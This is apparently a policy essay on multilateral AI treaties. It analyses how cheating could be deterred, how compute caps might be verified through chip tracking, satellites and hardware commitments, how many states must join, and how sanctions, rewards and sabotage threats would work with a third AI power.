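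The parties also need to agree on what counts as cheating. During the Cold War, NATO members and Japan kept a common list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union. Oye observes that the list made selective punishment easier, because nobody had to retaliate against a country for selling something not on it. A list of forbidden chips, training runs and research could do the same for AI. Without one, a false alarm or a dispute over a borderline project could bring down a treaty that relied on the threat of ending it.

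Another practical reason to prefer limited penalties is that AI projects restarted to punish a cheat might be hard to stop once the cheat had returned to compliance. Oye notes that arms manufacturers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has cancelled its own, and the companies and ministries running the AI projects might similarly refuse to stop.

### Deep treaties and broad ones

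States might avoid some enforcement problems by limiting membership. Stone and colleagues model a leading state that chooses how much effort to demand from the members of an agreement. The required effort is an equal burden for every member, but larger states add more to the common benefit. Small states' contributions barely change the benefit they receive, so they drop out first when the leader demands more. The leader can therefore choose between a demanding agreement with a few large states and a less demanding one with many states.

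They simulated this in a world with many small states, keeping those states' combined size fixed while raising the leading state's size from about a third of that total to half. The effort the leader demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86 on the model's scale, and contributors' share of the other states' combined size fell from 44 to 32 per cent. This trade-off did not appear in another example, where the smallest states were larger and every broader group could also sustain higher demands.

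If the model fits AI, the American lead in compute favours a strict treaty among a few states. But in the model, an outsider merely adds nothing to the common benefit, whereas one outsider that built superintelligence could undo everything the members had achieved. A shallow treaty that all the AI powers joined could also fail completely if its cap on compute was too high to prevent superintelligence. A state with few chips may give up very little today under a strict cap, so it might be easier to keep in the treaty than the model implies.

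### Whether anyone could punish a successful breakout

Advanced AI involves both the common benefit in the first enforcement example and the fixed prize in the second. When no state is close to superintelligence, limiting AI development is much like reducing pollution. Every state benefits from the others' restraint, small violations do limited damage, and the other states have time to respond. As superintelligence comes within reach, the chance to win everything matters more. A third member could therefore strengthen a treaty in its early years and weaken it later.

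Retaliation works only if the cheater is still vulnerable to it. Fearon points out that responding in kind can fail when a single violation shifts the balance of power. His example is a civil war, in which a faction that breaks a power-sharing agreement may destroy or permanently weaken its opponents. A state that secretly built superintelligence might do the same to its rivals.

The earlier example can be extended to include this possibility. Suppose again that b is 0.6 and c is 1, but that a cheat has some chance of becoming too strong to punish. If that happens, assume only that it keeps the annual payoff it had under the treaty. This is a cautious assumption, since a successful breakout would probably bring much more. The table gives the lowest value of δ at which states still comply:

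| Chance that nobody can punish the cheat | Two states | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 100% | Never | Never |

Three states still do better than two in every row but the last, and their advantage shrinks as punishment becomes less likely. If a breakout is certain to put the cheater beyond punishment, the threat of punishment cannot deter cheating, however many members there are and however patient they are.

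Nobody knows which row is realistic. A state might gain a decisive advantage within weeks of building superintelligence, or its rivals might have months to catch up, attack its data centres or cut off its supplies. A third AI power would make little difference in the faster case, but it could help in the slower one if it kept enough chips and researchers to respond, because the cheating state would have to stay ahead of two rivals.

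The parties would do better to punish preparations for a breakout, such as hidden chips or unauthorised training runs, while the cheat still needs things they can withhold. Oye suggests that states can carry out an agreement in stages and can also link an issue that may arise only once to recurring ones, such as trade. Both methods work only while the cheat expects to need the other parties in future, so those parties have to discover a breakout before it succeeds.

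## Verification among states with unequal access and intelligence

A treaty's members may need access to one another's laboratories, factories and data centres to discover a breakout in time. Inspectors with that access can also learn things unrelated to the treaty, such as how best to attack those sites. A third AI power adds another government that the inspections have to satisfy and that might misuse what they reveal.

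### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman ask why arms control is "exceedingly rare" when rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money by limiting their arms together. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, around 2.2 per cent of its output. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why arms control is so rare, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

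In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. (They get similar results when both can arm.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty is worth 5 to the state that might arm. A secret attempt would cost it 1 and have a 10 per cent chance of success, and success would be worth 40. If the attempt fails, the state keeps the benefits of the treaty unless the other state notices. If t is the chance that it notices, cheating is worth

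0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × (1 − t) × 5 − 1.

This is at most 5, the value of complying, when t is at least 56 per cent. If success were worth 50 instead of 40, t would have to be at least 78 per cent.

Spies and satellites may be good enough to reach that level, in which case the states don't need inspections. Otherwise, the state that might arm has to admit inspectors, which raises t but also exposes its weaknesses. Beyond some point, the other state would do better to exploit those weaknesses than to keep the treaty. If that point is a t of 70 per cent, a treaty is possible when successful arming is worth 40 but not when it is worth 50. If inspections exposed no weaknesses, inspectors could always watch closely enough to make a treaty work, however much successful arming was worth.

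Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and Special Security Office sites. These places could have hidden weapons work, but they also held secrets about Saddam Hussein's personal security while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

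Better-designed inspections can sometimes ease the problem. In talks with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting missile facilities anywhere, at any time, then realised it could not safely accept such inspections itself. It later devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

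The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, since other obstacles may also have prevented agreement. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often the trade-off is decisive.

### When secrets reach a third state

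In the model, the watching state has a reason not to exploit what it learns, because doing so would end a treaty it values. A state outside the treaty has no such reason. It could obtain the inspectors' findings from an ally or by spying, without revealing anything in return. In the example above, the risk of a leak could lower the highest safe level of detection from 70 per cent to 50, below the 56 per cent needed to deter cheating.

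Inspections can cause problems even when the third state that learns from them is friendly. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections of land and air forces because it feared Germany. Britain opposed them partly because they would have shown France how weak British forces were. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise, under the Locarno treaty of 1925, to protect it from a German attack.

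If all three AI powers must accept the same inspections, those inspections have to reveal enough to satisfy the most suspicious state without exposing more than the most vulnerable state will allow. Suppose the United States wants at least a 56 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and China will accept inspections that provide up to 70 per cent. The two can reach an agreement, but all three cannot if the third state insists on 75 per cent. Separate arrangements for each pair might help, although a state would probably object if a rival saw more of its facilities than it saw of the rival's.

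AI may also make inspections riskier for the inspected state. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also infer other secrets from the same data. A third state that obtained inspection records could store them and learn more as its AI improved.

### How to check limits on AI

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three parts: making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden existing chips. States differ in how much of this they could do alone.

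| Method | What it can reveal | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Any state with satellites or access to commercial images |
| Power records | Large, steady users of electricity | The host state; others need its utilities' help |
| Tracking chip production | Where new chips go | States with the factories; others need their records |
| Timing a chip's replies | Whether a chip is where its owner claims | States with access to the chip's replies and trusted servers nearby |
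| Inspecting data centres | Which chips are there and how they are connected | Other states only with the host's consent |
| Hardware that reports its use | What the chips are computing | Other states only with the host's consent and trust in the hardware |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Interviews need consent; secret informants do not |

Satellites are useful mainly for finding large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that classified data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Deliberate concealment makes detection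 harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

A strict cap is harder to verify because a smaller site can break it. A thousand H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 operations proposed by Scher and colleagues in about a month, and satellites might well miss a site of that size. Two other proposals would set the cap at 10^27 operations, which would take about 80,000 H100s to reach within a year at the same efficiency.

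Power records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill instead of an AI data centre, and between 335 and 1,325 data centres use more than that. An AI project using less than 0.1 megawatts would be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary businesses.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few factories make them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are also traceable, but roughly a million may be unaccounted for. Finding those chips would be hardest at the start of a treaty. If the parties then tracked all new production, hidden stocks could not easily grow.

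A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but unintrusive, and on-site inspection as well established but invasive. Inspectors could start work now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

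Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School, describes a way to check this without requiring states to hand over secrets. Hardware in a state's data centre produces "cryptographic commitments", short strings that tie the state to specific code and data without revealing them. The state later loads the same code and data into a neutral data centre, which all parties have inspected and none controls. Computers there confirm that the code and data match the commitments, test whether their use broke the rules, and release only the result.

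Some existing AI chips can produce such commitments. Recording devices on the network that connects the chips are another option, and might take only months to design and install. New security features inside the chips would take years, and rivals could not fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The network option still needs research, and both options assume inspectors have checked the data centre's hardware and can keep watching it.

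Having a neutral data centre report only a verdict becomes more valuable as the number of states grows. A full inspection report is more likely to leak when three governments read it than when two do, but a verdict of "compliant" reveals little to any of them. However, all three would have to trust the data centre and agree on where to build it.

Harack and colleagues consider interviews and other checks on staff quick to set up but too unreliable to support a treaty on their own. Small projects also have fewer employees who might reveal the work. Bans on research are harder to check than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring declared chips cannot rule out that researchers are developing better algorithms in secret data centres and using them there.

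### Why some states see more than others

Journalists, building permits and company documents reveal a lot about data centres in an open society. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness gave the Soviet Union an advantage, which helps explain why it favoured inspections and the Soviets resisted them. A closed state also has more to lose from inspections, because inspectors are more likely to see things that outsiders do not already know. Adding South Korea or Britain to a treaty between the United States and China would therefore probably cause fewer problems of this kind than adding another closed state.

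Despite its secrecy, China allows some outside inspection. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that international nuclear inspectors work there alongside national regulators. But those inspections cover its civil nuclear industry, and an AI treaty might also have to cover military data centres.

The United States and China can watch each other with their own satellites and spies. A middle power may depend on American intelligence about China and be unable to tell whether Washington is exaggerating. Public information can partly make up for this. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find sites housing about 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, but it looked only for large sites.

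Even the United States needs help to trace chips abroad. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American agents checked its sites with Singapore's police, and Singapore and Malaysia investigated whether chips sent through Malaysia had gone on to undeclared destinations. A treaty would need similar help from countries that host chips, whether or not they were AI powers.

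Some of those countries already cooperate with Washington. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, promised to work together against the smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China responded that it opposed exclusive groups, and it might be reluctant to accept an accusation based on records kept by America's partners.

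Large AI powers can also hide a small project more easily than newcomers can. If inspectors can count a country's chips to within 1 per cent, a state with a million chips could hide 10,000 within the margin of error, while a state with 20,000 could hide only 200. A newcomer might reasonably demand stricter accounting of the leaders' chips than of its own.

### False alarms

Inspectors and intelligence agencies can also accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. Coe and Vaynman leave such false alarms out of their main model, but note that frequent ones would make a treaty harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied.

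The number of judgements rises quickly with the number of states. If each of n states judges all the others, they make n(n − 1) judgements. A common inspectorate that judges each state once makes only n. Suppose that every judgement has an independent 5 per cent chance each year of producing a false accusation:

| States | Judgements by states | Chance of a year with no false accusation | Judgements by a common inspectorate | Chance of a year with no false accusation |
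|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 | 90% | 2 | 90% |
| Three | 6 | 74% | 3 | 86% |
| Five | 20 | 36% | 5 | 77% |

Over ten years, a treaty among three states would have a 5 per cent chance of avoiding any false accusation if the states judged one another, and a 21 per cent chance if a common inspectorate judged them all. At this error rate, any lasting treaty would need a way to resolve mistaken accusations before any state retaliated.

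Assuming independence may make national judgements look worse than they are. Different agencies could misread the same satellite image or believe the same unreliable informant. If all the agencies watching a state always made the same mistakes, a year without a false accusation would be as likely as under a common inspectorate. False accusations would be rarer than if the agencies erred independently, but each would be harder to dismiss because several governments would make it at once.

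With more than two states, the parties can also wait for a second accuser before acting. Suppose that each state has an independent 60 per cent chance of noticing a real violation by another. In a treaty between two states, the only observer catches 60 per cent of violations. If five states act only when at least two of the four observers accuse the same state, they catch 82 per cent of violations and have a 93 per cent chance of a year without a false alarm. Both figures are better than those for two states. Three states that require two accusers catch only 36 per cent of violations, because both observers must notice the violation.

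These benefits require observers that gather their own evidence and are willing to use it. If two of the five states were close allies, they might refuse to accuse each other. A state that depended on American intelligence would add little by seconding an American accusation.

### The price of a common inspectorate

A common inspectorate would also help states with weak intelligence services, because every party would receive the same findings. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an independent monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state complied. But the parties would have to trust that the monitor was impartial and that their rivals had not infiltrated it, and a government could reasonably doubt both after what happened in Iraq.

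An agent who infiltrated a common inspection body could expose every member's secrets at once, whereas an agent in a national inspection team would learn only what that team had seen. If the common body had more members, more governments would also have opportunities to place agents in it.

Staffing an inspectorate is simpler with two states, which can send equal numbers of inspectors. If three states do the same and two of them are allies, the allies supply two thirds of the inspectors. The third state might then demand a veto, which it could use to block findings against itself. Hiring only from countries without advanced AI would avoid this problem but exclude many of the people who understand the technology best.

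*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping one representative from each major bloc at chip factories at all times. Production could be overseen by an international body, by the main states independently, or by both. National intelligence agencies would also look for violations and report them to the international body, much as they do with nuclear weapons technology. Combining international and national oversight would let states check the international body's conclusions, but the extra judgements would bring back some of the false alarms.

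### What a third state changes about hardware guarantees

The same paper proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips. Under one kind of agreement, the processor would provide evidence of how the chip was used, and governments would decide how to respond. Under another, it would stop the chip from doing forbidden work. The paper's analysis of stability assumes two states or blocs and compares the agreements by how large an advantage each would give a defector. Built-in rules are attractive because a state whose chips enforced them would have to defeat the chips' protections or obtain other chips before starting forbidden work, whereas a state that expelled human inspectors could start at once.

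Rivals would have to trust the processor. One solution is for two blocs to each supply a processor for the same device, which locks if the two outputs do not match. Neither bloc could then exploit a secret flaw in its own processor, because the outputs would differ and the device would lock. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs would not collude.

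A third AI power might not believe that, since the other two would share an interest in keeping it behind. The third power could supply its own processor, but the designers would have to decide what happens when the three outputs differ. If all three had to match, any one bloc could lock everyone's chips. If two matching outputs were enough, no bloc could cause a shutdown alone, but two could overrule the third.

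A third state may also gain most when the other two come into conflict. Suppose the United States and China, which together hold more than 80 per cent of the world's AI compute, could each disable the other's AI chips, and a false alarm led both to do so. A third state with 2 per cent could then have more working compute than either. In an agreement between only two states, both might lose from such a conflict, which would give them a reason to investigate before acting. A third state that expected to gain might try to cause the conflict, for example by giving one side forged evidence against the other. The United States and China might therefore distrust its intelligence even when it was accurate.

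### Could anyone verify Chinese compliance?

In September 2026 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, argued that the United States could not check whether China was keeping a commitment on AI. He contrasted China with the Soviet Union during the Cold War and said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

Sacks had previously sounded more confident about tracking chips. In TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*, he said it was "very easy" to verify where chips were, because server racks are eight feet tall and weigh two tons. He was talking about smuggling, so the two statements are compatible: confirming that known American chips are still in a foreign data centre is much easier than finding every chip in China and checking what it does.

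Harack and colleagues argue in detail that verification is possible. They assume difficult conditions, including rapid improvements in algorithms, training spread across many small data centres and sensitive military uses of AI. Even so, they conclude that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though not today. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly finds that confident verification needs significant research progress.

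Sacks was therefore largely right about what the United States could verify in 2026, but he did not show that verification will remain impossible. The strongest remaining objection is that countries could build secret data centres, since equipment that verifies what declared chips are doing cannot find undeclared ones. How serious this problem is depends partly on the cap, because a project that needs 80,000 H100s is much harder to hide than one that needs 1,000.

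Researchers in the United States and China are working on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. It says the methods vary in maturity and need further testing.

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating as of mid-November, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how their leaders' agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Harack and colleagues consider AI weapons one of the hardest areas to verify.

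China has its own doubts about American compliance. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that its safety rules were effective for its own companies. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the two governments would check each other's domestic enforcement. With a third AI power, each government would have to convince two rivals that it could control its companies.

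### When states accept intrusive checks

Political change can make governments more willing to accept inspections. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader or social unrest can lead adversaries to limit their arms. States that previously relied on informal understandings tend to protect themselves with a lightly monitored treaty, while those that expected deception may take a calculated risk on a treaty with intensive verification.

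The 1987 missile treaty seems to fit the second pattern. After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

The United States and China expect each other to deceive, so a lightly monitored treaty would probably not satisfy them. A third AI power with a long informal understanding with one of them might see no need for intrusive checks between itself and that partner. It would probably have to accept such checks anyway, because the other country would not trust a treaty that exempted its rival's partner. A change of leader in Beijing or Washington could make the United States and China ready for intrusive checks while the third power was still unwilling.

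## Which states must join, and what to do about those that refuse

If the United States and China accepted intrusive inspections but a third AI power refused them, they would have to decide whether a treaty was worth signing without that state. This would depend on how much they would gain by limiting their own AI development while the third state continued.

### The minimum group

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Most hockey players at the time went without helmets, although many would have welcomed a rule that made everyone wear one. Schelling considers a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which some number of them may gain by cooperating even if the rest do not. The smallest such number is the minimum group.

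Suppose six states could build advanced AI. Restraint costs a state 1 and makes every state, including itself, safer by 0.4. Compared with a race among all six, the payoffs are:

| States that hold back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Two | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Three | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Four | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Five | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Six | 1.4 | |

If only two states hold back, each loses 0.2, but if three do, each gains 0.2, so the minimum group is three. Two would be enough if each state's restraint made everyone safer by 0.6 instead. In every row, states outside the group do better than its members, so each state has a reason to hope that others will form the group without it.

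Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines how many states would join a pollution treaty if each could join or leave freely. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the example, a treaty with three members is stable. If one left, the other two would abandon restraint because it would no longer be worthwhile for them, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.2. A treaty with four members is not stable, because one could leave, the other three would continue, and its payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1.2. Membership therefore shrinks to the minimum group of three, and the six states together get half of what they could have.

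All six states join if each one's restraint makes every state safer by only 0.18, because restraint is then worthwhile only if all six take part. But each state gains just 0.08 overall. This matches Barrett's later finding that large groups hold together only when the gains are small. When states choose how much pollution to cut, a treaty that could achieve a lot may have only two or three members.

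### Whether AI resembles pollution

Barrett assumes that states outside a treaty benefit from it without restraining themselves, which fits AI well. Barrett also assumes that each state's restraint adds the same amount, which is clearly wrong for AI. Which states join matters more than how many. The United States and China could achieve a great deal by pausing together, while a pause by Canada, France and Britain would hardly slow the race.

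A greater difference is that a single holdout could undo the members' work by building superintelligence. Suppose that there are three AI powers and that restraint lowers each one's payoff by 1. If all three hold back, each gets safety worth 1.8, but if even one carries on, nobody gets any. The only worthwhile treaty then includes all three. It is stable because a state that left would destroy the safety it shares with the others and lose a net gain of 0.8. But any of the three can prevent the treaty, and one will if it doubts the danger or thinks its chance of gaining from superintelligence is worth more than 0.8.

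AI probably falls between these two cases, because a holdout needs time to catch up. Until it does, the members of a smaller treaty are safer than they would have been in a race.

### How much time a smaller treaty would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That is close to the 22 months suggested earlier for a state with one hundredth of America's training compute. Both figures are rough estimates of the time needed to reach the point where the leaders stopped, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take from there.

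The smallest group of states that must join depends on how long a pause has to last. Suppose the American government values each year of delay at 1 and would lose 1.2 by pausing. A six-month pause would not be worth it, but a two-year pause with China would be. If safety research needed ten years and a shorter delay were useless, the United States and China would also have to win over or hold back every state that could catch up in that time. Scher and colleagues think even five years might be too short, and want a halt that could last for decades.

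More states would also become able to catch up during the treaty. According to the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a project that needs 80,000 H100s today would need about 330. This progress is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips. Without restrictions on research, a treaty that began with one or two possible holdouts could end with dozens.

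### A treaty run by two states

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed design for such a treaty. Any state could join, but an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Both would have to agree on every new policy, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the treaty from day to day. The council could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, or invite them to its discussions without a vote.

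Any training run between 10^22 operations and the main cap of 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A South Korean company training a modest model would therefore need permission from two foreign governments, while South Korea would have no say over American or Chinese models.

A separate cap of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the main cap, including many open-weight models that no treaty could take back. Members would have 120 days to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site.

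The council would have so few members because the rules would need frequent changes, and each additional veto would make changes harder. If each member had an independent 80 per cent chance of supporting a proposal to tighten the cap, two members would pass it 64 per cent of the time, three 51 per cent and five 33 per cent. The head of the technical body could tighten the cap alone in an emergency, but only for 30 days. A third seat might persuade a third AI power to join, but the treaty would adapt more slowly. The extra seat would also make the cap harder to loosen, which is an advantage if the members are more likely to become careless than to need new restrictions.

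Scher and colleagues leave open who else should sit on the council. They accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies or armed forces, will join only if the treaty serves their interests. They suggest that Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state, follow the rules without signing the treaty. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

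One weakness of this plan is that it gives seats to states with power over AI, so a contender that expects negotiations would have a reason to expand its AI projects first, in the hope of getting a vote.

### Two leaders first, or many states first

The draft assumes that the United States and China will agree first and then bring in the rest. Scher and colleagues expect almost every other state to follow, some reluctantly, because of the two countries' influence and their lead in AI. This order requires the fewest governments to agree at the start, and those two have the most AI development to stop.

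Starting with every state looks much harder. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in July 2026 that agreement among its 193 members was "almost impossible". Chatham House, a London research institute, warns that the UN's practice of deciding by consensus can reduce an agreement to whatever the least willing member will accept.

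Many of those governments may not want strict limits anyway. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with developing and using AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. Chatham House also finds that middle powers worry about losing access to advanced AI, which makes them less keen on strict rules.

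The best argument for starting with other countries is that the two leading AI powers do not want a treaty at present. Chatham House argues that the United States has no reason to bind its companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models and training methods. VOA reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may emerge only after a crisis.

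In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), they want mandatory testing, common standards and reports of serious incidents. They also want the UN to consider a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain levels of ability.

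Middle powers could use trade to put pressure on the leading AI powers. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept safety tests and independent audits. Suppose these precautions would cost a company 5% of its annual income. The company would comply if the group provided 30% of that income, but if a single country providing 3% made the same demand, the company would do better to leave that market.

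This could work for testing but probably not for a halt. A company that expected superintelligence to be worth far more than its present income would give up the 30, and its government might subsidise it. The group would have more leverage if it included the states that make chips and chip-making equipment, because they could slow development itself. But most of those states depend on the United States for their security. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) calls smaller nations "already dangerously dependent" and predicts that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice if they act together, although none of them alone can match the United States or China.

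A treaty between two states also has a legitimacy problem. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, objects that a private arrangement between Washington and Beijing would do nothing to verify compliance elsewhere or give other countries a voice. A government might refuse to sign such a treaty even if signing would make its country safer, because voters would see foreign inspectors enforcing rules their country had no part in writing. Refusal by a country that cannot build advanced AI would matter little, but refusal by a third AI power could be decisive, so the two leading states would be wise to bring such a power into the talks before settling the terms.

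The two approaches can proceed at the same time. The leaders could negotiate the cap while a larger group worked on incident reports and benefits for members. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Baerbock has also said groups of countries need not wait for all 193 to agree.

Rival blocs could make both approaches harder. In July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, it offers members training and cooperation instead of regulation, and no G7 country has joined. The American-led Pax Silica, a supply-chain group, has nearly two dozen members. The US State Department has drafted a letter telling 35 countries that they cannot belong to both camps, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US AI take‑sides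 draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble*. Only Kazakhstan has joined both so far. If the United States and China agreed on limits, each could bring its own bloc along. Until then, countries that might have formed a broad group have to consider which of the two powers they would offend.

### Rewards for joining

In the six-state example, a state that joins gives up 1 and gains 0.4 in safety, however many others have joined. A members-only reward worth more than 0.6 would therefore bring in every state. A penalty of that size on outsiders would have the same effect. Three founding members could provide the reward and still benefit, because each new member increases their combined safety by 1.2. But a state that knew latecomers would be rewarded would have a reason to wait.

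Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries that join security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Under their draft, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. The offer would appeal to a country that mainly wanted AI for its hospitals and factories, but much less to a strong holdout with its own chips, especially one that hoped to win the AI race.

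### Chip controls and sanctions

The draft would cut non-members off from AI chips and the equipment to make them. But a country that imports its chips could keep using the ones it already had, and better algorithms would make them more useful every year.

A stronger target, such as China, can try to replace the restricted chips with its own and can retaliate. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times. So the controls may slow China down while encouraging it to stop relying on American chips. After the United States tightened its rules that month, the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China had only suspended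 a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was about to expire.

These controls also give China little reason to sign a treaty, because the United States imposed them to stay ahead and would not necessarily lift them if China signed. They would encourage China to join only if the United States promised to relax them in return for Chinese restraint and China believed the promise.

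Sanctions on other goods can put pressure on a state that makes its own chips. In *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997), Barrett finds that a believable threat to stop trading with outsiders can bring every state into a treaty, in which case nobody has to carry it out. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. But the threat is less believable when members would lose valuable trade by carrying it out. They could cut off a small economy with little harm to themselves, but most countries would suffer badly from cutting off China or the United States.

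### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty. They argue that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to rush to build superintelligence. The draft by Scher and colleagues also allows members to disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions fail, and obliges the other members to help or at least not to interfere.

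The threat is believable only if the attacker would be better off carrying it out. Suppose a project would do the attacker 100 units of harm, and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. The expected benefit of attacking is then 50. If the target is weak and could do only 10 units of harm in return, the attack is worthwhile. If the target has nuclear weapons and there is a 10 per cent chance of a war that would do the attacker 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 100, and the attacker would do better to hold back. It would attack only if it expected the project to do it more than 200 units of harm. A government might well expect that much harm if it thought the project would end in human extinction, but might not if it feared only falling behind.

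A third AI power would change this kind of deterrence by making sabotage harder to attribute. When only two states have a motive for sabotage, the victim knows whom to blame, whereas with three it has to work out which rival was responsible. Covert attacks therefore become safer for the attacker, which makes a dash for superintelligence riskier. But the victim might also retaliate against the wrong state, or suspect sabotage when its equipment had simply failed.

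Sabotage also requires the attacker to find its target. A huge data centre is easy to find, but a site with a few hundred chips can be hidden, so the threat of sabotage would weaken as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed.

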